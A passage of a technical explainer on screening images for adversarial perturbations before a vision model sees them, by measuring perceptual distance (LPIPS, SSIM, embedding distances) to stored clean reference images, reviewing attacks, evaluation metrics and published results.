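# Detecting adversarial images by their perceptual distance from clean reference images

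## How a detector screens an image before the model sees it

An adversarial image is an image deliberately altered to make a computer vision model give a wrong output, usually through a change that people hardly notice. One defence is to screen incoming images with a detector before they reach the model. The detector stores reference images that its operator trusts to be clean, and measures the perceptual distance between each incoming image and the nearest reference image. Perceptual distance is a number that should increase with how different two images look to a person. If the distance is too large, the detector blocks the incoming image.

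### Adversarial images and the attacks that make them

A digital photograph stores three colour values for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. In the standard test, the attacker may change each value by at most 8, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 and write this limit as 8/255. The picture looks the same to a person, but a classifier, a model that gives each image one of a fixed set of labels, can get every image wrong. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the public leaderboard RobustBench lists an ordinary classifier whose accuracy on test images falls from 94.78% to 0.00% after an attack within this limit.

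Much smaller changes can be enough to alter a network's label for a single picture. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph from panda to gibbon by moving the image's values by about one step on a 256-step scale. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example. The 2014 paper explained the effect with a model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the average size of a weight is m, an attacker who moves every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, can shift the sum by εmn. Small changes to each value can therefore add up to a large shift, because an image has thousands of values. This calculation is exact only for linear models. For deep networks it was a hypothesis, which the paper supported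 by showing that attacks built on it work.

Let c be the classifier, x a clean image and x + δ its altered copy. The copy is adversarial if c(x + δ) ≠ c(x) and the size of δ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) instead requires c(x + δ) to differ from the true label, and relies on budgets small enough that the true label should not change.

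Two measures of size are common. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, and the 8/255 limit is an L∞ budget. L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values a little. The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The two budgets are far from equivalent. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attack that changes all of them by 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget.

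Most attacks follow the gradient of the model's error, which gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value increases the error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, moves every value by the full budget in that direction in a single step. It is quick, but Carlini and Wagner noted in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that it does not aim for the smallest change that would work. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point inside the budget, takes many small steps, and pulls the image back whenever a step leaves the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues found PGD clearly stronger. A CIFAR-10 model they had trained to resist attacks kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

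AutoAttack, the source of the RobustBench figures, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square, queries the model without using gradients.

The Carlini-Wagner attack uses optimisation to search for a small change, usually measured in L2, that still produces a wrong label. DeepFool moves the image step by step towards the nearest boundary between two labels and stops once it has crossed. With a visible patch, the attacker doesn't try to hide the change. They alter one region as strongly as they like, for instance with a sticker on a stop sign, and leave the rest alone, so the natural limit on a patch is its area.

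### The procedure

Write r₁ to rₖ for the references and d for the perceptual distance. The operator stores the references and chooses a threshold τ in advance. For each incoming image x, the detector then does the following:

1. It computes the distance d(x, rᵢ) to every reference.
2. It keeps the smallest of these, s(x) = min d(x, rᵢ), the minimum-distance score.
3. It flags x as adversarial and blocks it if s(x) > τ. Otherwise it passes x, unchanged, to the protected model.

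LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network, is an obvious candidate for d. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses it as a stand-in for true perceptual distance, which nobody can compute efficiently. *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates* (2025) gives a rule of thumb that an altered image generally looks similar to its original at an LPIPS distance below 0.2, and that people can clearly see the difference above 0.3.

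Suppose a camera photographs machine parts on a belt and the protected model sorts them. The store holds one clean photograph each of a gear, a bracket and a valve, and the threshold is 0.15. A clean photograph of a gear arrives, and later a copy of it that an attacker has altered to make the model label it a valve. The distances below are invented.

| Incoming image | Distance to gear | Distance to bracket | Distance to valve | Score | Outcome |
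|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean gear | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.08 | Passed on |
| Altered gear | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.19 | Blocked |

The altered gear scores 0.19, and the rule of thumb counts two images as similar below 0.2. A threshold set where people start to notice a difference would therefore have let it through. The example also depends heavily on its gear reference, which shows almost exactly what the camera sees. Without that reference, the clean gear would score 0.41 and the altered one 0.44, and the detector would block both. A higher threshold could still separate them, but only if it fell in the 0.03 gap between those scores.

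There seems to be no published evaluation of the simplest version of this detector, which uses LPIPS as the distance and a fixed store of clean images as the references. The evidence comes from close variants that use a different distance, set of references or rule for combining the distances.

When a detector blocks an image, the system usually returns no label and hands the case to a fallback (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*). A content moderation service can send the image to a human reviewer, a face recognition gate can ask for a second proof of identity, and a self-driving car can come to a safe stop. The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate depends largely on how expensive or disruptive the fallback is.

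### What "before inference" allows and excludes

Inference is the computation that turns a model's input into an output. A detector works before inference if it decides whether an image is adversarial before the protected model starts processing it.

A detector that screens images before the model sees them may still run a neural network of its own. A⁴D, a detector built by Krakover and colleagues, uses CLIP, a network that represents images and sentences as embeddings (lists of numbers) in one shared space. It compares the embedding of an incoming image with those of ten sentences such as "An image with noise", and needs 200 clean images to set up. Screening one image takes about 0.009 seconds on a single graphics card. Because A⁴D compares images with sentences, its accuracy is weak evidence of how well comparison with reference images works, but its speed suggests that an extra network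 need not slow a service down much. A minimum-distance detector also has to make k comparisons with reference images.

A detector that screens an image before the model sees it cannot use anything the protected model would compute from that image: its label, confidence, internal activations or gradients. *FeatureLens* (2025) divides detectors into those that analyse the input image and those that use the model's internal representations, and describes the second kind as more accurate, so giving up these signals is a real loss. Even the simplest signal that *GraphRectify* (2026) lists, the classifier's confidence in its top label, is unavailable before inference. The detectors of Zhang and colleagues also fall outside the definition, because they act after the protected model has run, though before the system gives an answer. They refuse an image when the top label's score is too close to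 the runner-up's.

Comparing an image with references of its predicted class is also a different design, although it looks similar. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) describes one such score, a kernel density that adds up the image's similarity to stored examples of the predicted class. In the belt example, the attack makes the model answer "valve". A detector with access to that label can compare the image with the valve reference alone, and finds a distance of 0.47, far larger than it would be for a real valve. The minimum-distance detector lacks the label and finds the gear reference nearby, so it must rely on the difference between 0.08 and 0.19. Good results for a detector that uses the predicted class are therefore weak evidence for one that works before inference.

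Because of this restriction, the detector also cannot tell whether an altered image would have fooled the model. It detects only that the image is unusually far from the references, so it may block a failed attack or a harmless photograph taken from a new angle. But an operator can put the same detector in front of any model, including one whose internals they cannot inspect. Krakover and colleagues tested A⁴D on attacks against four different classifiers without needing access to any of them.

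### How detection differs from a robust model

Most work on adversarial images focuses on changing the model. In adversarial training, developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images. This lowers its accuracy on clean images. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Later models do much better but still lose accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with undefended models of the same or a closely related architecture and found average losses between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the size of the perturbation allowed.

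The gain in robustness is substantial but incomplete. The newer RobustBench table includes a CIFAR-10 model with 93.60% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack. Stronger attacks reduce the second figure to 73.10%, which means the model still mislabels more than a quarter of the test images.

Another approach, purification, transforms every image before classification to try to remove the attacker's change. The model then classifies the processed copy, so clean images also lose any detail that the processing destroys.

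A detector alters neither the model nor the image, so the model performs exactly as before on the images the detector lets through. This preserves performance on those that are clean but leaves the model unprotected against attacks the detector misses. An operator can also use a robust model, and Sharawy and colleagues treat detection as a complement to such models. Combining them could help a distance-based detector, because if a robust model forces attackers to make larger changes, those changes should be easier to measure.

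### Counting detections and false alarms

The false positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags, and the detection rate, often called the true positive rate, is the share of adversarial images that it flags. Either rate alone is of little use, because a detector that flags every image has a perfect detection rate. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, a detector flagged at least 99% of successful attacks but also 93.6% of clean images. After adversarial training of the classifier, the detector kept that detection rate and its false positive rate fell to 32.2%.

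The false positive rate and the detection rate both depend on the threshold. In another invented example, five clean images score 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.17, and four adversarial ones score 0.11, 0.16, 0.19 and 0.24. A threshold of 0.15 flags one of the five clean images and three of the four adversarial ones, for a false positive rate of 20% and a detection rate of 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.18 removes the false positive but lowers the detection rate to 50%.

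AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented scores form 20 pairs of one clean and one adversarial image, and the adversarial image scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Even with this AUROC, a threshold high enough to avoid all false alarms on these images would miss half the attacks.

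AUROC also depends heavily on the attack. Against one classifier, Krakover and colleagues report values above 0.99 for FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, but only about 0.78 for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool. They attribute the gap to the shape of the changes. Changes made by Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool tend to follow edges already in the image, while those made by the other attacks look more like added noise, to which CLIP is sensitive. The size of the changes may also matter. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack were limited to perturbations of 8/255, whereas Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool search for a change just large enough to flip the label, and the experiment does not separate the effects of shape and size. An average over attacks can hide such a gap, and none of these figures covers an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to fool both it and the model.

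## What perceptual distances measure

A detector that compares images needs a distance that stays small between clean photographs of the same thing and grows when an attacker alters one of them. The simplest candidate is the L2 distance between the two images' colour values, but it can be large even when the change is harmless. Suppose a 32 by 32 pixel image, the size used in CIFAR-10, has a black left half and a white right half. Moving the border one pixel to the left turns 32 pixels from black to white. This changes 96 colour values from 0 to 1, so the L2 distance is √96, or about 9.8, although the picture looks almost the same. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 produces a distance of only 1.74, less than a fifth as large. With the original picture as the reference, any L2 threshold low enough to catch the attack would also block the shifted picture.

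Rotation causes the same problem. Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) point out in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* that small rotations can fool a classifier without people noticing, yet produce images far from the original in pixel distance. L2 can also understate a visible change. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring changes the look of an image a great deal but produces only a small L2 distance. Both errors arise because L2 treats every pixel separately, while people see patterns made of many pixels.

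SSIM (structural similarity index) dates from 2004 and compares small windows of the two images instead of single pixels. It builds on an older index, whose formula appears in Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*. For two windows with means μₓ and μᵧ, variances σₓ² and σᵧ², and covariance σₓᵧ, the older index is

[2μₓμᵧ / (μₓ² + μᵧ²)] × [2σₓᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

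The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical windows give 1. SSIM adds a small constant to the numerator and denominator of each fraction to keep the result stable in nearly uniform windows, then averages over all windows. Since SSIM measures similarity, a detector would use 1 − SSIM as its distance.

SSIM can rate changes of equal size very differently. Without the formula's constants, brightening every pixel by 8/255 in a smooth window with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.02 gives an index of 0.998. Random noise of plus or minus 8/255 leaves the mean and covariance unchanged but more than triples the variance, so the index falls to 0.45. In a heavily textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2, the same noise gives 0.99. This fits everyday experience, since grain is easier to see in a clear sky than in gravel. SSIM handles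 shifts less well because they misalign the two windows, and Zhang, Isola and colleagues note that it was not designed for images with large geometric distortions.

### LPIPS step by step

The activations that LPIPS compares are the numbers a neural network computes, layer by layer, on the way to its output. Each layer produces a grid of positions, and each position holds a list of numbers, one per channel. A channel responds to a particular kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. To compare two images, LPIPS does the following:

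1. It runs both images through the same network and keeps the activations of several layers. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supplies five.
2. At each position, it divides the list of activations by its length, so that the squares of the numbers sum to 1.
3. It subtracts one image's list from the other's and multiplies the difference in each channel by a weight.
4. It squares these weighted differences and adds them up over the channels.
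5. It averages the results over all positions in the layer.
6. It adds up the averages of all the layers.

In symbols, with ŷ for the normalised activations, w for the weights, l for the layer, and H and W for the height and width of its grid:

d(x, x₀) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σₕ,ᵥ ‖wₗ ⊙ (ŷₗₕᵥ − ŷ₀ₗₕᵥ)‖²

Here h and v pick out a position in the grid, and ⊙ multiplies channel by channel.

Suppose a layer has only two positions and two channels, and all weights are 1. At the first position, one image produces the activations (3, 4) and the other (4, 3). Normalising gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the squared differences sum to 0.08. At the second position, the images produce (0, 2) and (0, 5). Both become (0, 1), so the difference is zero, because normalising keeps the ratio between the channels and discards the overall strength of the response. Averaging over the two positions gives 0.04 for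 the layer. If a second layer contributes 0.05, the LPIPS distance is the sum, 0.09.

Different versions of LPIPS give different numbers for the same pair of images. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* leaves out the learned weights and takes the square root of the total, which turns 0.09 into 0.3. Under the rule of thumb with limits of 0.2 and 0.3, that moves the pair from below the lower limit to the upper limit. Distances computed with AlexNet also tend to be about twice those computed with ResNet-50, a newer classifier. An operator who takes a threshold from a paper therefore has to use the same LPIPS version and network.

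### The human judgements behind LPIPS

To find the weights, Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected about 484,000 human judgements. Participants saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph with two altered copies, and chose the copy closer to the original. The alterations included noise, blur, compression, colour changes, warping and the typical flaws of image-processing networks, but not adversarial attacks. The researchers then kept a trained network fixed and fitted only the channel weights to people's choices. For VGG, a classifier larger than AlexNet, they fitted 1,472 weights.

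People often disagree about such patches. If four out of five prefer one copy, a distance that picks that copy scores 80%, and people themselves score only 73.9%. Even without the learned weights, AlexNet's activations scored 68.9%, about halfway between L2 (63.2%) and people, while SSIM scored 63.1%. Adding the weights raised the score by another 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points on the outputs of real image-processing software. Retraining the whole network on the judgements made it worse on those outputs. Most of the benefit seems to come from the network's original training, since networks with random weights did little better than the older measures.

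A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily give a better perceptual distance. Zhang, Isola and colleagues found that networks whose features worked better for classification also tended to agree better with people about how similar images are. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work in which better classifiers can agree less with people. It also questions whether a perceptual distance needs deep networks at all, and proposes one built on linear prediction instead.

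The small patches are a more serious limitation for a detector. The researchers chose them partly to keep a picture's meaning from influencing people's answers. Their data therefore show how people judge changes in texture and colour, but provide little evidence about how similar two separate photographs of a gear look.

### DreamSim and embedding distances

A detector can also compare whole images. Networks such as CLIP and DINOv2 turn an image into a single embedding, and the detector measures the L2 distance or the angle between two embeddings. An embedding need not keep a separate entry for every position, so two photographs can have similar embeddings even if an object has moved between them.

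Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) argue in *DreamSim* that older perceptual distances capture colour and texture but miss differences in layout, pose and content. They generated about 20,000 sets of three synthetic images and asked people which of two variations looked more like the third image. They then joined the embeddings of CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO and fine-tuned the combination on the answers. The resulting distance, DreamSim, outperformed earlier learned distances and large vision models at retrieving and reconstructing real images. It depends heavily on foreground objects and what the image shows, although Fu and colleagues found that it also responds to colour and layout.

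*When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations* applied the same human judgements to CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and SynCLR separately, and tested whether this made them more useful for standard vision tasks. Neither project tested which distance best separates clean images from adversarial ones. In the belt example, DreamSim should give a clean image of a gear at a slightly different angle a smaller distance from its reference than LPIPS would. But an 8/255 attack doesn't change the gear's pose or shape, so a distance that depends mainly on those may barely increase.

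Embeddings also take up less storage. *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings* (Moayeri and Feizi, 2021) uses SimCLR, a network that represents each image with 2,048 numbers. LPIPS with AlexNet needs more than 500,000 per image. At four bytes per number, 10,000 references take up about 82 megabytes with SimCLR and at least 20 gigabytes with LPIPS, unless the detector recomputes the LPIPS activations for every comparison.

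### How visible adversarial changes are

LPIPS owes its weights to ordinary distortions, so its agreement with people on adversarial images needed a separate test. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* ran one with seven types of attack at three strengths, on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Participants saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second, and then the other image for a second. They had to say whether the two were the same. (Moayeri and Feizi, who reuse the data, describe the images as side by side for two seconds, but the original paper is clear that they came one after the other.) The study gathered about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. It defines the perceptibility of an attack as the share of answers that called the images different:

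| Attack | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ (2, 4 and 8 out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| JPEG (changes in the frequencies that JPEG stores) | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Spatial (slight warping) | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD (limited by LPIPS) | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA (limited by LPIPS) | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so the small L∞ attack was close to invisible. Attacks at the usual 8/255 budget were noticeable, at least when people were looking for a difference. These attacks targeted adversarially trained classifiers, and the changes needed to fool an ordinary classifier may look different.

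The PPGD results show how much the meaning of an LPIPS value depends on the version used. At its large setting, this attack could move an image by a distance of up to 1.0, measured with AlexNet and the square root, yet participants noticed a difference only a quarter of the time. By the rule of thumb, a distance of 1.0 would be far into the range that people see clearly.

LPIPS nevertheless ranked the attacks much as people did. Its average distance for each attack and strength had a correlation of 0.94 with perceptibility. Moayeri and Feizi repeated the comparison with the L2 distance between SimCLR embeddings and obtained 0.854. Both correlations use averages over many images, so an operator cannot infer from them how reliably either distance ranks individual images, as a detector must.

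Recolouring accounts for part of SimCLR's lower correlation. SimCLR trains a network to give altered copies of the same photograph similar embeddings and different photographs distant ones. One of the alterations is a random change of colour, so the network becomes less sensitive to colour shifts. People noticed the large recolouring attack in 75% of the answers, more than any other attack, but its embedding distance was too small to reflect this. Without the recolouring attacks, the correlation rises to 0.892. A detector based on SimCLR distance would also be less sensitive to recolouring, although this should help it ignore harmless changes in lighting.

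### Why matching human sight can hurt detection

A distance that matches human perception may still be poor at detecting changes that people miss. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* describes a hypothetical perfect perceptual distance d* and a limit ε* below which nobody can tell two images apart. Suppose a detector uses d* and its references include the photograph that the attacker altered. If the attack is invisible, the altered copy lies within ε* of that photograph, so its minimum-distance score is at most ε*. The operator must therefore set the threshold below ε* to catch the attack. But every clean image that looks different from all the references scores more than ε*, so the detector blocks those images too. On the belt, it would reject any gear that had visibly turned since the operator took the reference photograph.

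If the store lacks the original photograph, the attack may not raise the score at all. If the distance obeys the triangle inequality, the attack can raise the score by at most the distance between the altered image and its original, which for d* is again at most ε*.

A perceptual distance can detect an adversarial image only to the extent that the attack is visible or the distance differs from human sight. A detector needs a distance that ignores harmless differences people do see, such as a gear that has turned, and reacts to faint patterns they overlook. SSIM helps somewhat because it responds to noise in smooth areas. In examples from Zhang, Isola and colleagues, a deep network tended to rate noise that forms patterns across neighbouring pixels as a smaller distortion than SSIM did. CLIP's sensitivity to added noise, which Krakover and colleagues used to explain A⁴D's results, would also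 help. But a noise-sensitive distance will also give higher scores to clean photographs taken with a cheap camera or in a dark room.

A distance that agrees with human judgement makes it easier for a single threshold to cover several types of attack, provided the distances it gives to attacks are also large compared with those between clean images. Pixel distances differ enormously between types of attack, because warping an image slightly can change its colour values far more than an L∞ attack does. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* found that LPIPS gives much more similar distances to different types of attack, and Moayeri and Feizi found the same for SimCLR.

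Moayeri and Feizi's own detector fits a linear rule to SimCLR embeddings of clean and adversarial images instead of measuring distance to references. The rule can give weight to the directions in which attacks move an embedding and ignore the rest. Trained on five examples of each of eight attacks on ImageNet, the detector correctly classified 68.5% of images as clean or adversarial. For most of these attacks, the test used the large setting from the human study, so many of the changes were visible. The result suggests that embeddings contain traces of an attack, but an ordinary L2 distance gives every direction the same weight, so harmless variation can hide those traces.

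### Whether similar distortion means similar detectability

Puccetti and colleagues tested whether the size of a change determines how easy it is to detect. If it did, an operator could test one attack and expect the same result for others of similar size. They applied twelve attacks in 222 configurations to 100 CIFAR-10 images. For each altered image they computed twelve measures of distortion, including L2, L∞ and an older measure related to SSIM, but not SSIM or LPIPS. They then ran two detectors, each with a false positive rate of about 2%. MagNet uses a network trained on clean images to reconstruct the input, and flags the input if the reconstruction differs too much. Feature Squeezing compares the classifier's outputs on the original input and on simplified copies, so it needs the protected model and can't work before inference.

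The researchers trained a program to predict from the twelve measures whether the detectors would catch an image. They trained it on one attack and tested it on another, scoring the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On one classifier, the scores were 0.64 and 0.70 between Boundary and HopSkipJump, two related attacks that use only the classifier's labels. Most other pairs on that classifier scored below 0.3. On a second classifier, more pairs had moderate scores, up to 0.62, but detection of several attacks could not be predicted from any other attack. The researchers conclude that testing a defence on fewer attacks is risky, even when their distortions look alike.

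A similarity score may reveal little about whether a detector will catch an adversarial image. In the paper's data, an FGSM image and a PGD image both scored 0.99 on the older relative of SSIM, but both detectors missed the FGSM image and caught the PGD image. The PGD image also had a somewhat larger L2 distance (2.25 against 1.66), so the difference in detection could be due to the size of the change, its pattern, or both.

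The same problem affects the overall detection rates. MagNet caught 99% of the PGD images and 5.7% of the FGSM images, but the PGD configurations allowed changes of up to 10 and the FGSM configurations at most 0.01. A predictor trained on small distortions may also fail on large ones because its training data included none. The experiment is therefore better evidence against generalising from one attack to another than against a link between distortion and detection.

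A minimum-distance detector bases its decision directly on distance, so an attack that barely moves the image in the detector's own distance can barely change the score. The attack's size in another measure predicts that change much less reliably. Two attacks with the same 8/255 budget may lie at quite different LPIPS distances from the original, and an operator has to measure both with the detector's version of LPIPS.

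## References that show the same content as the input

A minimum-distance detector is most likely to work when one reference shows exactly what the incoming image should show. The distance to that reference then depends only on later changes to the image, such as compression, resizing or an attack. The reference can be an original the operator has on file, or an earlier clean frame from a fixed camera. The detector can also make a reference from the input, by removing noise from it or generating a new picture from its caption.

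### An original on file

In *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models*, Hill (2026) used DINOv2 to measure how far altered photographs are from their originals. DINOv2 divides an image of 518 by 518 pixels into a grid of 37 by 37 patches and computes an embedding for each patch. Hill compared each patch with the patch at the same position in the original, using cosine distance, which grows with the angle between the two embeddings. The score was the 99th percentile of the 1,369 patch distances, so only about 14 patches had a larger distance. A strong change in a small area can raise this score, but averaging over all patches would dilute the change.

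The test used 100 photographs and an adversarial copy of each. The attack could change each colour value by up to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than three times the usual 8/255. It targeted the embeddings of CLIP and two similar networks, but not those of DINOv2. Hill also made 200 harmless copies by saving the originals as JPEGs or by shrinking them to 94% of their size and enlarging them again. Every adversarial copy scored higher than every harmless one, giving an AUROC of 1.0, and a threshold of 0.224 separated the two groups.

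The result shows that comparison with an original can work when the change is large. Hill didn't try a smaller budget, and seems to have chosen the threshold on the same images. The alterations were designed to disrupt image generators, and Hill didn't check whether they would fool a classifier. The distance also depended on the network. On 15 of these pairs, the average patch distance was 0.13 to 0.18 with DINOv2, but only about 0.05 with a version of CLIP that uses a 7 by 7 grid.

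Both kinds of harmless copy left everything in the picture in the same place. In a second test on 25 photographs, Hill added stronger compression, shrinking to half size, and a crop that kept the central 80% and enlarged it to the original size. The AUROC fell to 0.75. The cropped copies had an average score of 0.86, almost four times the threshold, and the detector flagged all of them.

Cropping has this effect because it misaligns the patches. Enlarging the central 80% to full size magnifies the picture by a quarter, so a detail halfway between the centre and the edge moves outwards by about 32 pixels. Each patch is 14 pixels wide, so the detector compares that detail with content more than two patches away. Patches near the centre still match, but the score depends on the worst-matching 1% of patches.

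Hill then switched to the embedding of the whole image, which depends much less on the position of each detail. The average distance from the original was 0.003 for the mildly compressed copies, 0.042 for the crops, and 0.135 for copies made by gpt-image-1, an OpenAI image generator that Hill had asked to reproduce each photograph exactly. The AUROC rose to 0.989. (Hill also reports that no harmless copy scored above the lowest-scoring generated one, but in that case the AUROC would be 1.)

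The 0.989 therefore measures detection of redrawn photographs, not adversarial images, and the 0.75 seems to as well. The false alarms on crops would occur whatever the attack, since they involve only clean images. It is less clear whether the whole-image embedding would still catch attacks. As Hill notes, it can't distinguish a very faithful reproduction from an untouched picture, and an attacker wants an adversarial image to look like a faithful reproduction. Aligning the input with the reference before comparing patches might work better, but the experiments didn't test this.

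Software can also misalign an input and its reference. Phones often store a photograph sideways, with a tag that other programs use to rotate it. Hill's code at first ignored the tag, so 28 of the 100 altered copies were sideways relative to their originals. The AUROC was still 0.9998, and Hill noticed the mistake only when looking at the pictures. In a working detector, the same mistake with a clean photograph would probably cause a false alarm.

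An operator who can match an input to its original can give the protected model the original instead. This removes the attack without requiring a precise threshold. Detection is then useful mainly for finding out that someone attempted an attack.

### Codes instead of stored originals

Some operators can't keep the originals, for example because the images are private. Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates*, propose storing a code for each image instead. A server can then check whether two images are within a set distance of each other using only their codes.

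To build the code, the scheme gives each position i in the image a different random number aᵢ. If xᵢ is the colour value at that position, the image becomes the polynomial

σₓ(z) = ∏ᵢ (1 − aᵢz)^xᵢ

The scheme calculates with remainders after division by a prime p, which is slightly larger than the number of colour values. Its code consists of only the coefficients up to zᵗ, where t sets the distance limit.

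To compare two images, the server divides one image's polynomial by the other's, which cancels every factor they share. For example, if the first image has the values (3, 5, 2) and the second has (4, 5, 1), dividing the second polynomial by the first leaves (1 − a₁z) / (1 − a₃z). The degree of the numerator is the total amount by which the second image's values exceed the first's, and the degree of the denominator is the total amount by which they fall short. Both are 1 here. The extended Euclidean algorithm can recover these degrees from the codes if the degrees are small enough. The images match if each degree is below about t/2.

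Asghar and colleagues flag an input when it matches a stored image. They consider an attacker who slightly alters a known picture, such as one on a cloud provider's list of prohibited images, to avoid recognition. Detectors that compare a query with the same user's earlier queries also flag close matches. A minimum-distance detector would have to do the opposite and block inputs that match nothing.

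The scheme's guarantee is less useful for security when the rule is reversed. The paper proves that two images within the limits always match. In the original use, this prevents an attacker from escaping detection with a small change, but in the reversed use it only ensures that the code never causes a false alarm on a clean image close to a reference. Security would instead depend on images outside the limits not matching. The paper supports this with simulations and an estimated error probability below 2⁻⁵¹ for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, but doesn't prove it. The estimate also doesn't cover an attacker who searches for a distant image with a matching code.

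The codes are short only when the limit is very tight. With t = 15,052, the code for such an image is 21.5% of the size of the uncompressed image. But this limit allows an average change of only a tenth of a step per colour value on the 256-step scale, less than JPEG compression usually causes. For their timing tests, Asghar and colleagues set t to 1% of the largest possible distance and divided the image into 1,000 blocks. By their formula, the codes are then about 2.3 times the size of the image. Comparing two images took about 13 seconds on a laptop processor, although a server could process the blocks in parallel.

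The scheme also compares colour values position by position, so a crop or shift would cause the same problem as in Hill's test. The store must contain the input's original, too. When Asghar and colleagues compared the 9,459 photographs in Imagenette with one another, fewer than 2% of the pairs matched, even with t at about 5% of the largest possible distance. A reversed detector would therefore block almost any clean photograph whose original was missing.

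### Earlier frames from a fixed camera

A fixed camera keeps the background aligned, and the operator can collect as many clean frames as they like. The light still changes, however. None of the experiments described here used a fixed camera, but Asghar and colleagues measured the effect of brightness and of two attacks on 1,000 photographs, always comparing the changed copy with its original:

| Change to the photograph | Average LPIPS distance |
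|---|---|
| Brightness reduced by a quarter | 0.024 |
| Brightness halved | 0.114 |
| FGSM, strength 0.02 | 0.052 |
| FGSM, strength 0.05 | 0.245 |
| PGD, strength 0.02 | 0.015 |
| PGD, strength 0.05 | 0.047 |

LPIPS is much less sensitive to lighting changes than a pixel distance is. Reducing the brightness by a quarter changed the colour values about four times as much as FGSM at strength 0.05 did, but its LPIPS distance was only a tenth as large. This is consistent with LPIPS discarding the overall strength of the activations at each position.

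PGD is harder to separate from a change in lighting. If the strengths are on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the standard budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, lies between the two strengths in the table. A PGD attack of that size would have an LPIPS distance between 0.015 and 0.047, and a clean photograph with a quarter less light falls in the same range. The operator would need references from many times of day and kinds of weather, so that every clean frame has a close match. Random noise from the camera sensor limits how close that match can be. Averaging many clean frames removes most of the noise from the reference, but not from the incoming frame.

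A harmless new object is a harder case. If the camera watches an empty loading bay and someone leaves a cardboard box in view, the frame is clean, but no reference contains the box.

Whether the detector blocks the frame depends on how it combines local distances. With Hill's score, a box that covers 4 by 4 patches, or 1.2% of the picture, is enough to decide the result. The patches inside it show entirely different content from the reference, as they did in the cropped photographs, so the detector would very likely block the frame. The box has less effect on an average over the whole picture, as in LPIPS. If the local distance is 0.6 across a box that covers 5% of the frame, the box adds 0.03 to the average. But an attack that adds 0.03 at every position gets the same score, so no threshold can separate the two.

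The detector could instead use the median patch distance, which a small box would barely affect. An attack spread over the whole frame would still raise the median, but a small adversarial patch would barely affect it, so the detector would miss the patch. Distance from the empty bay shows that something is new, but not whether it is harmless.

Many cameras are there to capture new objects. A model that looks for people in the loading bay is of little use if the detector blocks every frame with a person in it. An operator can check the frame with the box and add it to the references, which works for objects that stay in place but not for people walking past. Adding every accepted frame automatically would be risky, because an attacker could submit a frame altered just enough to stay below the threshold, wait for it to become a reference, and then alter the next frame slightly more.

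### Denoising the input to make a reference

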